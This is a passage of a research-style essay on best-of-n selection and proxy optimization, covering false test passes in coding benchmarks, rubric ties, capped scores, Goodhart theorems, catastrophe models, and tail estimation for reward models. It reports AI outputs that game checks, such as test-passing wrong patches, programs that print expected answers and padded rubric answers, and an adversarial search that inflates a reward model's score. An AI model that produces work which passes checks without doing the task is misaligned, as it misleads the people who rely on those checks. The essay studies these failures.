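The factor in brackets is the chance that at least one candidate passes, which rises towards 1 as n grows. The ratio a/s is the share of passing candidates that are correct, and doesn't depend on n. In the example, a is 0.01 and s is 0.0298.

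| Candidates n | Average number that pass | Submits a correct program | Submits a wrong program | Passing winner is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 9% | 17% | 34% |
| 100 | 3 | 32% | 63% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 34% | 66% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 298 | 34% | 66% | 34% |

This gives the bounded-search objection little support. A small search submits fewer wrong programs, but only because it more often has nothing to submit.

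Better tests or a better assistant would help more. Correct programs always pass the tests and wrong ones pass 2 percent of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 50, from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 2. For a passing program to be correct 90 percent of the time, the developer would have to cut the pass rate of wrong programs to about 0.1 percent or raise the share of correct programs to about 15 percent.

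When ratings have several levels, the top-rated candidate's chance of being correct can rise and then fall before it settles as the number of candidates grows. Suppose 1 percent of programs get five stars and 60 percent of those are correct, 9 percent get four stars and 80 percent of those are correct, and 30 percent of the rest are correct. The top-rated program is correct 61 percent of the time for ten programs, 73 percent for 35, and 60 percent for a thousand or more. The decline stops there because five stars is the maximum rating.

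### How often wrong programs pass real tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They scored programs with the original tests and used much larger test suites to check which passing programs were correct. For most models they had at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often, and for many of these models, even unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o. One passing program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests missed the mistake because they contained only whole numbers.

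The team then gave one point for each correct submission and subtracted points for each false pass. With a four-point penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with no penalty for computation. More attempts lowered the score because the tasks differed in difficulty. Models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a larger share of passes is false. The effect was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradual for the Code Llama models, and the team found no intuitive reason for the difference.

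An example with easy and hard tasks shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the two kinds are equally common, and the assistant writes a correct program half the time on easy tasks and one time in a thousand on hard ones. Suppose also that 2 percent of wrong programs pass on either kind. Going from 10 to 1,000 programs per task raises the share of tasks with a correct submission from 49 to 51 percent, and the share with a wrong one from 10 to 49 percent. For any single task, the chance that a passing submission is correct stays the same.

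Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but tests catch a smaller share of them. Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed ranged from 1.5 percent for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. Weaker models' passing programs are still less reliable, because weaker models write many more wrong programs. A developer who switches to a stronger model therefore can't assume that the same share of wrong programs will pass.

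False passes are also common on more realistic work. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source software, runs only the test files that changed along with the original fix, so a patch can break something else and still pass (*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, 2025). In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) found that patches by Claude Opus 4.8 passed on 85.0 percent of the tasks. AI auditors then searched for new tests that the original fix passed and the model's patch failed. After this search, only 58.2 percent of tasks still had a passing patch, so the auditors overturned nearly a third of the passes. Some of the rejected patches may be acceptable alternatives, since the audit treats the original fix as right on every input.

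Human reviewers apply a broader standard than tests do. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who wrote them. They also reviewed human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted, and rejected about a third of them. Adjusted for this, roughly half of the test-passing AI patches were not good enough to accept. Some rejections concerned only code quality. The models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had no chance to revise their work.

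Tests can also be too strict, which makes a pass less trustworthy. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in which some tests rejected correct programs because they required details that the instructions never mentioned. Other tests let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers named this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of tasks, compared with 4.1 percent for a review led by AI agents. If the assistant's tests rejected half of its correct programs and still passed 2 percent of the wrong ones, a passing winner would be correct only 20 percent of the time.

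Repeating an imperfect check doesn't necessarily help either. Iyengar studied eight AI judges of answers to competition mathematics problems and found that a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of them. Compared with a single call to a randomly chosen judge, a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent and of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, so accepted answers became slightly less reliable. On a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine calls raised the average ceiling on accuracy from 57 to 64 percent.

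### Answers with full marks on a rubric

A rubric usually gives each requirement a weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the standard score as the total weight of the requirements met, minus any penalties, divided by the total positive weight and clipped to between 0 and 1. Very different answers can tie under this formula, even below the maximum. If correctness is worth five points and five presentation requirements are worth one point each, an answer that is correct but meets none of the presentation requirements scores 0.5, as does a wrong answer that meets all five.

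Candidates that tie at the maximum score can still differ in ways the rubric doesn't score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 rubric items for 500 prompts. Items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and items about things to avoid carried 8.6 percent. Two answers with full marks can therefore differ greatly in padding, overconfidence or subtle errors.

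Ties can also waste training data when a developer uses the scores for training. A common method generates a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that group. This happened in 24.5 percent of the 32,653 groups that *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) examined, almost always because every answer met every requirement.

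### The tie-break as a second selection

Real systems often break ties with a rule, such as taking the first passing candidate, the shortest, or the one that needs the least computation to run. For independent draws, taking the first is equivalent to choosing at random, because the order carries no information. It also saves computation, since the search can stop at the first pass. In Iyengar's simulations of competition programming, stopping there gave about the same success rate with 5 to 25 percent less computation.

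When a system generates candidates systematically, the order in which it tries them matters a great deal. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) studied two programs that repair software by trying many small edits and submitting the first that passes every test. SPR orders the edits by hand-written rules, and Prophet by patterns learned from human repairs. Of 69 bugs in eight applications, 19 had a correct patch in the standard search space. In seven of the applications, wrong patches that passed typically outnumbered correct ones by at least hundreds to one, so a random choice among passing patches would almost always have been wrong. Yet the first passing patch was correct for 11 bugs with SPR and 15 with Prophet, mostly because of the order in which they tried the edits.

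Long and Rinard also enlarged the search spaces. The larger spaces contained correct patches for more bugs, but SPR and Prophet often repaired fewer. Testing the extra candidates took time, and more wrong patches passed the tests before the systems reached a correct one.

Breaking ties by picking the shortest or cheapest candidate makes the number of candidates matter again. Suppose one in a hundred of the assistant's passing programs just prints the expected answers, and that such a program is always shorter than a real merge function. With random tie-breaking, a passing winner is one of these programs 1 percent of the time, however large the search. If the assistant submits the shortest passing program, the share is still about 1 percent with ten candidates, but rises to 26 percent with 1,000 and 95 percent with 10,000. The winning test score is the same in every case. The search now selects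 for extreme shortness among passing programs, and nobody has checked whether shorter programs tend to be better.

A well-chosen tie-break can add information. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) made 26 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, and at least one attempt succeeded on 64.4 percent of tasks. Choosing one attempt by generated and existing tests solved 43.7 percent. On most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests distinguished the top correct patches from the top incorrect ones. Choosing by a trained model's ratings solved 42.8 percent. Using the tests and the model together, with the model's rating separating patches that passed the same number of tests, solved 51.0 percent.

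But that rating can also be wrong. With only the final patch as input, and not the record of how the agent produced it, the model's result fell from 42.8 to 37.6 percent. In one failed attempt, the model's attention was highest on passages where the agent said its fix worked, and the model wrongly rated the patch as correct. If a tie-break favors candidates with confident commentary, a larger pool of tied candidates gives it more of them to choose from.

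### Capping a score to limit heavy-tailed errors

A developer can deliberately create ties by capping the score, so that all candidates above some level count as equal. If ties are broken at random, this is the same as filtering at a fixed threshold. Kwa and colleagues suggest such a filter as a model of a *satisficing* agent, which chooses at random among the actions it considers acceptable.

The table gives the winner's expected true value under different caps for the earlier example, a scorer that scores 99 percent of programs exactly right and has an error tail of 0.01/x². The values come from numerical integration and apply to searches large enough that some candidates almost certainly reach the cap.

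| Cap on the score | Share of candidates that reach it | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.6% | 2.1 |
| 2.5 | 0.9% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.08% | 0.8 |
| None | | falls towards 0 |

A cap of 2.5 works well here. The winner is worth 2.2 on average whether the assistant writes a thousand programs or a billion, so large errors no longer dominate the selection. But the cap discards the ranking among the best programs. A perfect scorer would find a program worth 4.9 among a million, while the capped score can't distinguish that program from one worth 2.5. The developer also has to know where to set the cap. If it is set at 4, most programs that reach it do so because of an error, and the developer can't tell this from the scores alone.

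The protection comes from the ties, not from the limit on the score. Squeezing all scores into the range from 0 to 1 with a formula that preserves their order would also bound the errors, but it wouldn't change which program wins, just as taking logarithms wouldn't. Kwa and colleagues write that a bounded reward can prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but they are discussing training, which depends on average rewards. Squeezing the scores does help there, because a huge error then adds little to the average.

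A cap on outcomes also may not make plans tie. In Yudkowsky's capped cauldron example, the plan with the self-copying refillers still had a slightly higher expected score. Rounding expected scores to two decimal places would make the plans tie, and the choice would then depend on the tie-breaking rule.

Capping does the most harm when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. Researchers who train agents on Atari games often clip each change in score to between −1 and 1, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that clipping can be harmless when the reward was not the real goal. Their counterexample is a stock-trading agent, because profit is its real goal and a few huge gains or losses can outweigh everything else. Suppose the developer clips each day's profit to between −$1,000 and $1,000. One strategy earns $1,000 on 99 days out of 100 and loses $1 million on the remaining day, while a second earns $500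 every day. The clipped score averages 980 for the first strategy and 500 for the second, so the agent chooses the first, even though it loses an average of $9,010 a day.

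## Is a high-scoring candidate also extreme in what the score ignores?

A scorer measures only some of a candidate's properties. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a checker that runs the visible tests but doesn't measure resource use, so a program that passes could need any amount of memory. The worry about extreme solutions is largely about such unscored properties. In the cauldron story, the damage is to the workplace, which isn't part of the score. The bounded-search objection would be much stronger if a limited search didn't affect unscored properties, as is the case in one simple model.

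### Independent features

Suppose each of the coding assistant's programs has 1,000 features, such as its memory use and the number of files it changes. Each feature is normally distributed, independent of the others, and measured in standard deviations from its average. The score is a weighted sum of the features, with the weights scaled so that the score also has a standard deviation of 1.

The weights define a direction in the 1,000-dimensional feature space, and a program's score is its position along that direction. If the features are independent and normal, the score is statistically independent of the program's position in every perpendicular direction. Choosing the best of n programs therefore shifts the average position only along the scored direction, by the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is 3.24 for a thousand programs.

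The winner's shift of 3.24 is small in this space. A random program's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squared features that average 1 each, so its distance is about √1,000, or 31.6. Nearly all programs lie close to that distance, because the standard deviation is only 0.7. The winner among a thousand programs lies at about 31.8. If the score weights all the features equally, each one shifts by 0.1. If the score depends on a single feature, that feature shifts by 3.24 and the other 999 have the same distribution as in a random program.

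Even an ordinary program has some extreme features. A random program has two or three that lie more than three standard deviations from their averages, and the winner has about as many. Overall distance from the average program is also a poor way to detect an extreme feature, even a harmful one such as the share of the customer list a program deletes. A program with one feature six standard deviations from average typically lies at a distance of 32.2, well within the normal range.

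### Correlated features and thresholds

Unscored features are rarely independent of the score. If a scorer favours long programs, and long programs tend to need more memory, selection raises memory use even though the scorer never measures it. As with the errors of a second test, the average shift in a normally distributed feature, in standard deviations, is its correlation with the score times the expected maximum of the standardised score. With a correlation of 0.3 and a thousand programs, the shift is 0.97 standard deviations.

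A shift of that size does little harm if the harm grows in proportion to the feature. But some harms begin only past a threshold. For example, a program may crash a server if it needs even slightly more memory than the server has. The table gives the chance that the winner exceeds a threshold three standard deviations above the average.

| Candidates n | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
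|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 10 | 0.13% | 0.44% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.13% | 1.7% | 10% |
| 1 million | 0.13% | 5.4% | 46% |

With a correlation of 0.3, searching over a thousand programs makes a crash about 13 times as likely, though the typical top-scoring program is still far below the crash threshold.

Only a few features can drift like this if they are independent of each other, because the squares of their correlations with the score can't add up to more than 1. At most 11 such features could each have a correlation of 0.3. But features with a common cause can drift together. If program length affected a thousand unscored features, they could all shift by one standard deviation.

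A harm can also depend on a combination of features that are harmless separately. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a railway junction where an agent controls the switches for two trains. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight and at 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, which just causes a delay. If both turn, they crash, and the value is 0. A proxy could match these values for three of the four outcomes but rate the crash at 1.0, and a perfect optimizer would choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state of a finite world perfect, optimizing a proxy that is wrong about a single state can reduce human value to its minimum.

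Their theorem describes what happens as optimizing power grows without bound. With 20 switches there are about a million settings. If the proxy overrates one disastrous setting, a search that draws 1,000 settings at random will find it about once in a thousand searches. Limiting the search therefore protects against the disastrous setting, provided that the usual way of generating settings doesn't favour it.

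### Features that compete for a resource

Scored and unscored features often draw on the same money, time or attention. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world where people value several attributes and a constraint eventually forces trade-offs between them. A robot maximizes a proxy that increases with some attributes and omits the rest.

They prove that if the optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resource to raise a scored one, and increase the proxy score.

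The minimum might still be tolerable, but a further theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing any such proxy eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level. First, for every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. This roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns can satisfy the first condition, because each further gain in a scored attribute eventually becomes worth less than what people give up for it.

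Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality. Suppose that no attribute can go below zero, and that revenue and quality start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16. Shifting resources until all four equal 5 raises utility to 20. Continuing to the proxy's maximum, where revenue and quality are about 7.1 and the others are 0, lowers it to about 14.1. They found a similar rise and fall for every possible pair of proxy attributes.

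Both theorems assume that the robot eventually reaches the proxy's maximum, so they don't cover a search that stops after a thousand candidates. We can calculate that case in the linear-normal model. Suppose a program has L interchangeable features that must add up to a fixed total. Any two then have a correlation of −1/(L − 1). With two features, selecting the best of a thousand candidates on one lowers the other by 3.24 standard deviations. With five, each of the four unscored features falls by 0.81, and with 1,000, each falls by 0.003. A limited search therefore does the most damage when the whole loss falls on a single unscored feature, for example when the fastest programs are fast because they skip the backup.

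Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that limited optimization can help. Small improvements in the proxy raise true utility if the proxy contains the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource and the robot doesn't waste resources.

According to Cross and colleagues, Neth argued that the model covers too few kinds of proxy, because a proxy could respond to every attribute and still be simpler than what people value. Cross and colleagues extend the analysis to such proxies and find conditions under which some of them are also catastrophic.

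### Why full maximization goes to a corner

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, wrote that a system optimizing a function of only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This is largely because a linear function over a region with flat sides has its maximum at a corner, where as many constraints as possible are at their limits. *Spontaneous Reaction Silencing in Metabolic Optimization* (2009) proves that for almost every linear objective with a finite maximum, the best point is a single corner.

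An objective that omits some variables can be one of the exceptions. If an omitted variable can change without affecting the scored ones, all its values score the same and the choice among them depends on the tie-break rule. If it shares a constraint with the scored variables, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, maximization can push it to its limit. Russell's "often" is therefore right for a maximizer when omitted and scored variables commonly share constraints.

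Best-of-n selection stays far from the corner when there are many features. Suppose a program has 1,000 independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the score counts the yeses. A full maximizer reaches the corner, with a score of 1,000. The best of a thousand random programs scores about 551, and the best of a billion scores about 596. Reaching the corner would take around 2^1,000 programs, a 302-digit number. Any further features that are independent of these 1,000 stay about half yes and half no, however many programs are sampled.

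This addresses Russell's worry only for searches that draw candidates independently. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) concerns a highly competent machine pursuing imperfectly specified preferences. Such a machine might reach the corner by reasoning about which features to change.

### When most attainable outcomes are bad

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent will tend to cause a catastrophe if it maximizes a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. In their model, a policy leads to one of a huge number of possible outcomes. The agent knows the exact probability of each outcome under each policy, and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

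The paper defines catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about the world or about people's preferences achieves at best the *contemporary value*. For example, a robot with an untrained control network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. An agent that understands the world perfectly but maximizes an arbitrary reward function achieves at best the *primordial value*. It would rearrange the world to suit that function, probably destroying much of what people care about. The paper assumes that the primordial value is far lower than the contemporary value, and calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the two.

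A follow-up by the same researchers, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), replaces these reference points with the value of deploying no agent and the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. Its example is the building game Minecraft. If every block in the world were random, the player's city would be gone, but the world would be very unlikely to contain the buildings the player most detests. A catastrophe in this sense undoes what people have built, and is much milder than what a malicious agent could do.

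The main theorem of the earlier paper gives the minimum information that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the safety threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the average chance that a fully informed agent could bring about that outcome if it tried. D is the KL divergence (a measure of how different two distributions are) between two coins. The first coin's probability of heads is the safety threshold, and the second's is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward there. If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits.

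The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. The proxy must therefore rank many safe outcomes above the unsafe ones, so that the agent is likely to find an attainable safe outcome before it turns to an unsafe one.

Four billion bits is half a gigabyte, a manageable amount. Marklund and colleagues reach much larger figures for a coding agent by supposing that one safe outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The strength of their conclusion therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are.

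It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the rewards of similar ones. An extended theorem allows groups of outcomes with identical rewards, but still rules out generalization between groups. Real scorers are useful largely because similar programs tend to have similar value, so this assumption favours the pessimistic conclusion.

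*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) presents a closely related model in which no catastrophe occurs. It also studies selection from many possible responses using limited information about preferences. In this model, a response that the preference data don't cover is as good on average as an ordinary one, so choosing it by mistake only loses the benefit of the search. Marklund and colleagues instead assume that most of what a capable agent could bring about is far worse than what happens by default.

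The theorem has no parameter for the number of candidates because the agent finds the exact maximum over all policies. For weaker agents, Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: however little information the designer can provide, optimizing some proxy by some positive amount beats the contemporary value, as long as some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. This supports the objection in principle, but the law doesn't specify how much optimization is safe.

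An invented example shows how the danger could grow with search. Suppose ordinary plans lead to one of 1,000 equally likely harmless outcomes, while one plan in a million leads to a disastrous outcome, and nearly all of these disasters are different. The proxy gives each outcome a random rating. In a search of a thousand plans, the chance that the top-rated plan is disastrous is less than two in a million. With a million plans it is about one in a thousand, and with a billion it is about one half. The chance grows because ordinary plans keep leading to the same 1,000 outcomes, while almost every disastrous plan adds a new outcome that might get the top rating. If the proxy rated each plan independently, even when two plans led to the same outcome, the chance would stay at one in a million for a search of any size.

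## What tails do the scores of real reward models have?

In the earlier examples, the winner's value depended on the tail we assumed. Nobody knows the tail of a real reward model in advance, so researchers estimate it from a sample of scores. In most of these estimates, the tail looks light, but the usual tools can mislead badly. They also measure the tail of the score U, while the theorems about selection depend on the tail of the error X.

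### Quantile plots

A quantile plot compares a sample of n scores with a reference distribution. The analyst sorts the scores and plots the i-th smallest against the value below which a fraction (i − ½)/n of the reference distribution lies. If the scores have the same shape as the reference, the points form a straight line.

On a normal plot, points that bend upward at the right end indicate a tail heavier than the normal distribution's. The distribution need not be heavy-tailed, though, because exponential scores also bend upward. An exponential plot separates the cases better, since power-law scores bend upward on it and normal scores bend downward.

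The last few points are unreliable. In a sample from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the gap between the two highest scores averages 1, however large the sample, and it exceeds 3 in one sample in 20. A single point far above the line is therefore weak evidence of a heavy tail.

### The Hill estimator

The *Hill estimator* gives a number instead of a picture. If scores above some level u follow a power law with tail exponent α, then ln(X/u) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, where X here stands for any score above u. Averaging these logarithms over the k highest scores, with the next score down as u, gives an estimate of ξ = 1/α:

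ξ̂ = (1/k) × [ln(X₁/X₍k+1₎) + ln(X₂/X₍k+1₎) + … + ln(Xk/X₍k+1₎)],

where X₁ is the highest score, X₂ the second highest and so on.

Suppose the five highest scores are 80, 40, 25, 20 and 16, and k is 4. Dividing the top four by the fifth gives 5, 2.5, 1.56 and 1.25, whose logarithms are 1.61, 0.92, 0.45 and 0.22. Their average, ξ̂, is 0.80, which implies a tail exponent of 1.25. The standard error is roughly ξ̂/√k, or 0.40, so these scores are consistent with anything from an exponent of about 0.6 to no power law.

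A larger k reduces the random error but includes more scores from the body of the distribution, where the power law may not hold. Analysts therefore plot the estimate for many values of k and look for a flat stretch. Some distributions produce no flat stretch at realistic sample sizes, and statisticians call the resulting plots "Hill horror plots" (*Adaptive tail index estimation*, 2025).

That paper lists shifted power laws among the distributions that cause them, and shifts are a particular problem for reward models. Adding 100 to every score in the example changes the estimate from 0.80 to 0.18, and the implied exponent from 1.25 to 5.4. The true exponent doesn't change, because it describes the limit at very high scores, where an extra 100 points is negligible. A reward model trained on comparisons between responses learns only differences between scores, so its zero point is arbitrary,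 which makes a Hill estimate from a modest sample arbitrary too.

The estimator also gives a positive number when there is no power law. For a large standard normal sample, it gives about 0.21 from the top 5 percent of scores, 0.13 from the top 1 percent and 0.08 from the top 0.1 percent. The steady decline suggests that the tail is not a power law, but an analyst who computed only the first figure would report a tail exponent of about 5. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on statistical methods for contaminated data, similarly warns that the estimator still produces an exponent for bounded tails, around 9 or 10 in the paper's simulations, but that this exponent does not indicate which averages are finite.

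### Fits above a threshold

Analysts can avoid the problem of the zero point by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses over a high threshold. This estimates ξ directly, whether it is positive, zero or negative. With k scores above the threshold, the standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√k if ξ is above −0.5. With a hundred such scores and ξ near zero, the standard error is about 0.1, which is too large to reliably distinguish an exponential tail from a power law with exponent 5.

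In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) tested how easily such fits go wrong. Four language models each completed 30,000 prompts, and an automatic classifier gave every completion a probability of being toxic. Zhou wanted to know whether models with similar average toxicity could differ in ξ, and set the rules for accepting a difference before running the full experiment. Under those rules, Zhou rejected three results that a less careful researcher could have published.

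In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, which left 100 scores above the threshold, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fits passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two models takes at least 1,570 scores above the threshold for each.

Those estimates near 0.9 were wrong as well. A ξ of 0.9 implies a power law with infinite variance, but a probability can't exceed 1. The classifier gave many clearly toxic completions scores close to 1, and fitting a curve to that cluster falsely indicated a heavy tail. Zhou then replaced each probability s with ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. On that scale, the four estimates for the top 1 percent ranged from −0.18 to about zero.

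The last false result depended on the choice of threshold. Zhou compared the models at five thresholds, and a pair of models appeared to differ by 0.14 at only one. But each model's estimate rose and fell by a similar amount as the threshold changed, so the difference was probably noise.

These are toxicity scores. The second problem need not arise for a reward model's raw scores, which usually have no maximum. Small samples and thresholds chosen for convenience can mislead with either kind of score.

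### The early evidence from two reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models to see whether their theorem about heavy-tailed errors was likely to apply in practice. The models were Starling 7B and a small OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B.

They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The small model's scores looked approximately normal, but the team called Starling's ambiguous. Starling's scores had a slightly longer upper tail than a normal distribution, and one point stood out on the exponential plot. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 among the highest scores but fluctuated elsewhere. An estimate of 0.20 corresponds to a power law with exponent 5, but normal scores can produce the same figure over part of the range.

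Kwa and colleagues then had Llama 7B-chat generate 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored them with Starling. This time the upper tail looked light by every measure. The scores were close to normally distributed, with a longer lower tail, the exponential plot bent downward, and the Hill estimate did not stabilize. They gave this result more weight because a chat model is a more realistic source of candidates than random tokens.

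Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for high-scoring inputs. Their method repeatedly changes tokens in whatever way seems to raise the score. It is a faster version of one that other researchers had built to get around chatbots' safety training. After 1,000 rounds, the best input scored 2.24, while Llama's own responses averaged 0.33. The probability that Llama would write that input is e^(−1,340), or about 1 in 10^582.

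No best-of-n search would draw such an input, and finding it raised the score by less than two points. If Llama produced it 1 percent of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.019 (the paper gives 0.026, which doesn't match its other figures). This is some evidence that improbable inputs don't get enormous scores, but it comes from one search method and one reward model. Kwa and colleagues accept that a stronger method might find a heavier tail.

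### Near-normal tails on mathematics problems

*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* examined how a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored many completions of the same partial answer. A small Llama model wrote the first 100 tokens of an answer to a competition mathematics problem, then completed that opening 5,000 times. For two such openings, the paper compared the top 20 percent of scores with a truncated normal distribution on a quantile plot. R² was 0.996 for one and 0.999 for the other, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a straight line. A normal distribution fitted all 5,000 scores less well, with R² values of 0.985 and 0.971. The upper tails in nine further cases also followed a normal curve closely.

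These figures are less decisive than they look. A quantile plot sorts the values on both axes, so R² is high for almost any smooth tail. An exponential tail plotted against a normal one would still have an R² of about 0.98. The measured values favour the normal tail, but most of the thousand points in each fit lie just above the cutoff, and only five belong to the top 0.1 percent. By the 3/n rule given earlier, a flaw that none of the 5,000 completions exploits could still have a base rate of 0.06 percent.

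The paper uses these fits to choose where to sample. Its method samples a few completions from each of several openings, predicts from each tail how high the best score could go, and uses the remaining samples on the most promising opening. With 1,000 completions per problem, it raised the total of the best scores on 30 problems from 92.9 to 120.2. The reward model assigned those scores, so the gain could include scoring errors as well as better answers. The researchers leave the structure of the reward model's errors to future work.

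Near-normal tails aren't universal either. Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 responses to each prompt with a gold model, a reward model that stands in for true value. For the four prompts they plotted, the scores deviated systematically from a normal distribution, particularly in the tails.

The measured tail also depends on whether researchers combine scores from different prompts. If scores are normal for every prompt but vary more for some prompts than for others, the combined sample has a heavier tail than the scores for any single prompt. Student's t distribution, for example, is a mixture of normal distributions with different variances, and it has power-law tails. Best-of-n search works on one prompt at a time, so the relevant tail is the one for that prompt.

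### Tails that vary between prompts

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail of the scores for each prompt and used it to decide how strongly to select. They rescaled scores to between 0 and 1 and applied the Hill formula to the reciprocal of each score's distance from the maximum. Their parameter κ comes from approximating the probability that a response scores within d of the maximum as d^(1/κ).

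They call a prompt heavy-tailed if κ is large, which means that many responses score close to the maximum. The chance that a response scores above 0.9 is one in ten billion when κ is 0.1, 10 percent when κ is 1, and 79 percent when κ is 10. The scores are bounded, so no prompt has a heavy tail in the usual sense. In the notation of extreme value theory, ξ equals −κ, so the prompts they call heaviest-tailed are the furthest from a power law. Their scores resemble those of a test suite that many programs pass, and the theorem about heavy-tailed errors doesn't apply to them.

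With 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts, the estimates of κ varied widely from prompt to prompt. Hsu and colleagues use about √n of the top scores, or 32 here, which gives each estimate a standard error of about 18 percent, so some of the variation is noise. They warn that the estimates become much less reliable with fewer than about 50 responses, and that a distribution with several humps can also distort them. The fixed-size fault described earlier creates such a hump.

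Hsu and colleagues tested how selection affects true value by generating 4,096 answers to each of a set of mathematics and multiple-choice questions and simulating searches over up to 1,024 of them. They combined three language models with four reward models. Larger searches improved accuracy at first. In many combinations, accuracy then fell while the selected answer's score kept rising, though in some, plain best-of-n search worked well at every size tested.

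Their alternative chooses a response at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be chosen. When κ is small, the weights rise exponentially with the score, so the rule mostly picks from the few highest-scoring responses. As κ grows, the weights rise more nearly in proportion to the score, and the choice spreads across many responses. In their experiments, this rule generally avoided the late decline and reached higher accuracy than a fixed cautious rule. This makes sense even without heavy tails, since small differences between scores near the maximum may be a poor guide to which answer is better.

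### From the tail of the scores to the tail of the errors

Kwa and colleagues treat light-tailed scores as a strong indication of light-tailed errors. This inference is valid if true value and error are independent. Let m be the median true value. At least half of all candidates have a true value of m or more, and by independence, the same is true of candidates with large errors. So the probability that a score exceeds t + m is at least half the probability that an error exceeds t, and the errors can't have a heavier upper tail than the scores.

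The inference also works without independence if true value is bounded. When V lies between 0 and 1, as it does for answers that are right or wrong, subtracting it changes a score by at most 1, so the scores and the errors have the same kind of upper tail. Without independence, however, light-tailed errors don't ensure that more search improves true value. In experiments on mathematics questions by Hsu and colleagues, accuracy fell in many of the larger searches. Heavy tails can't explain that decline, because scores and true values both lay between 0 and 1 and no error could exceed 1. A likely cause is that errors depended on the answers. Yano and Ishibashi, for example, found that incorrect answers usually had more widely spread scores.

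The inference can fail when true value has no lower limit and the errors depend on true value. The program described earlier, which overwrites the customer list, might score 8 out of 10 but have a true value of −1,000, which makes its error 1,008. If the damage from such programs follows a power law, so do the errors, even though the scores are bounded. We should therefore expect light-tailed scores from a scorer that misses large harms, even when value and error are both heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues consider this combination unusual, which it would be if it arose only by coincidence.

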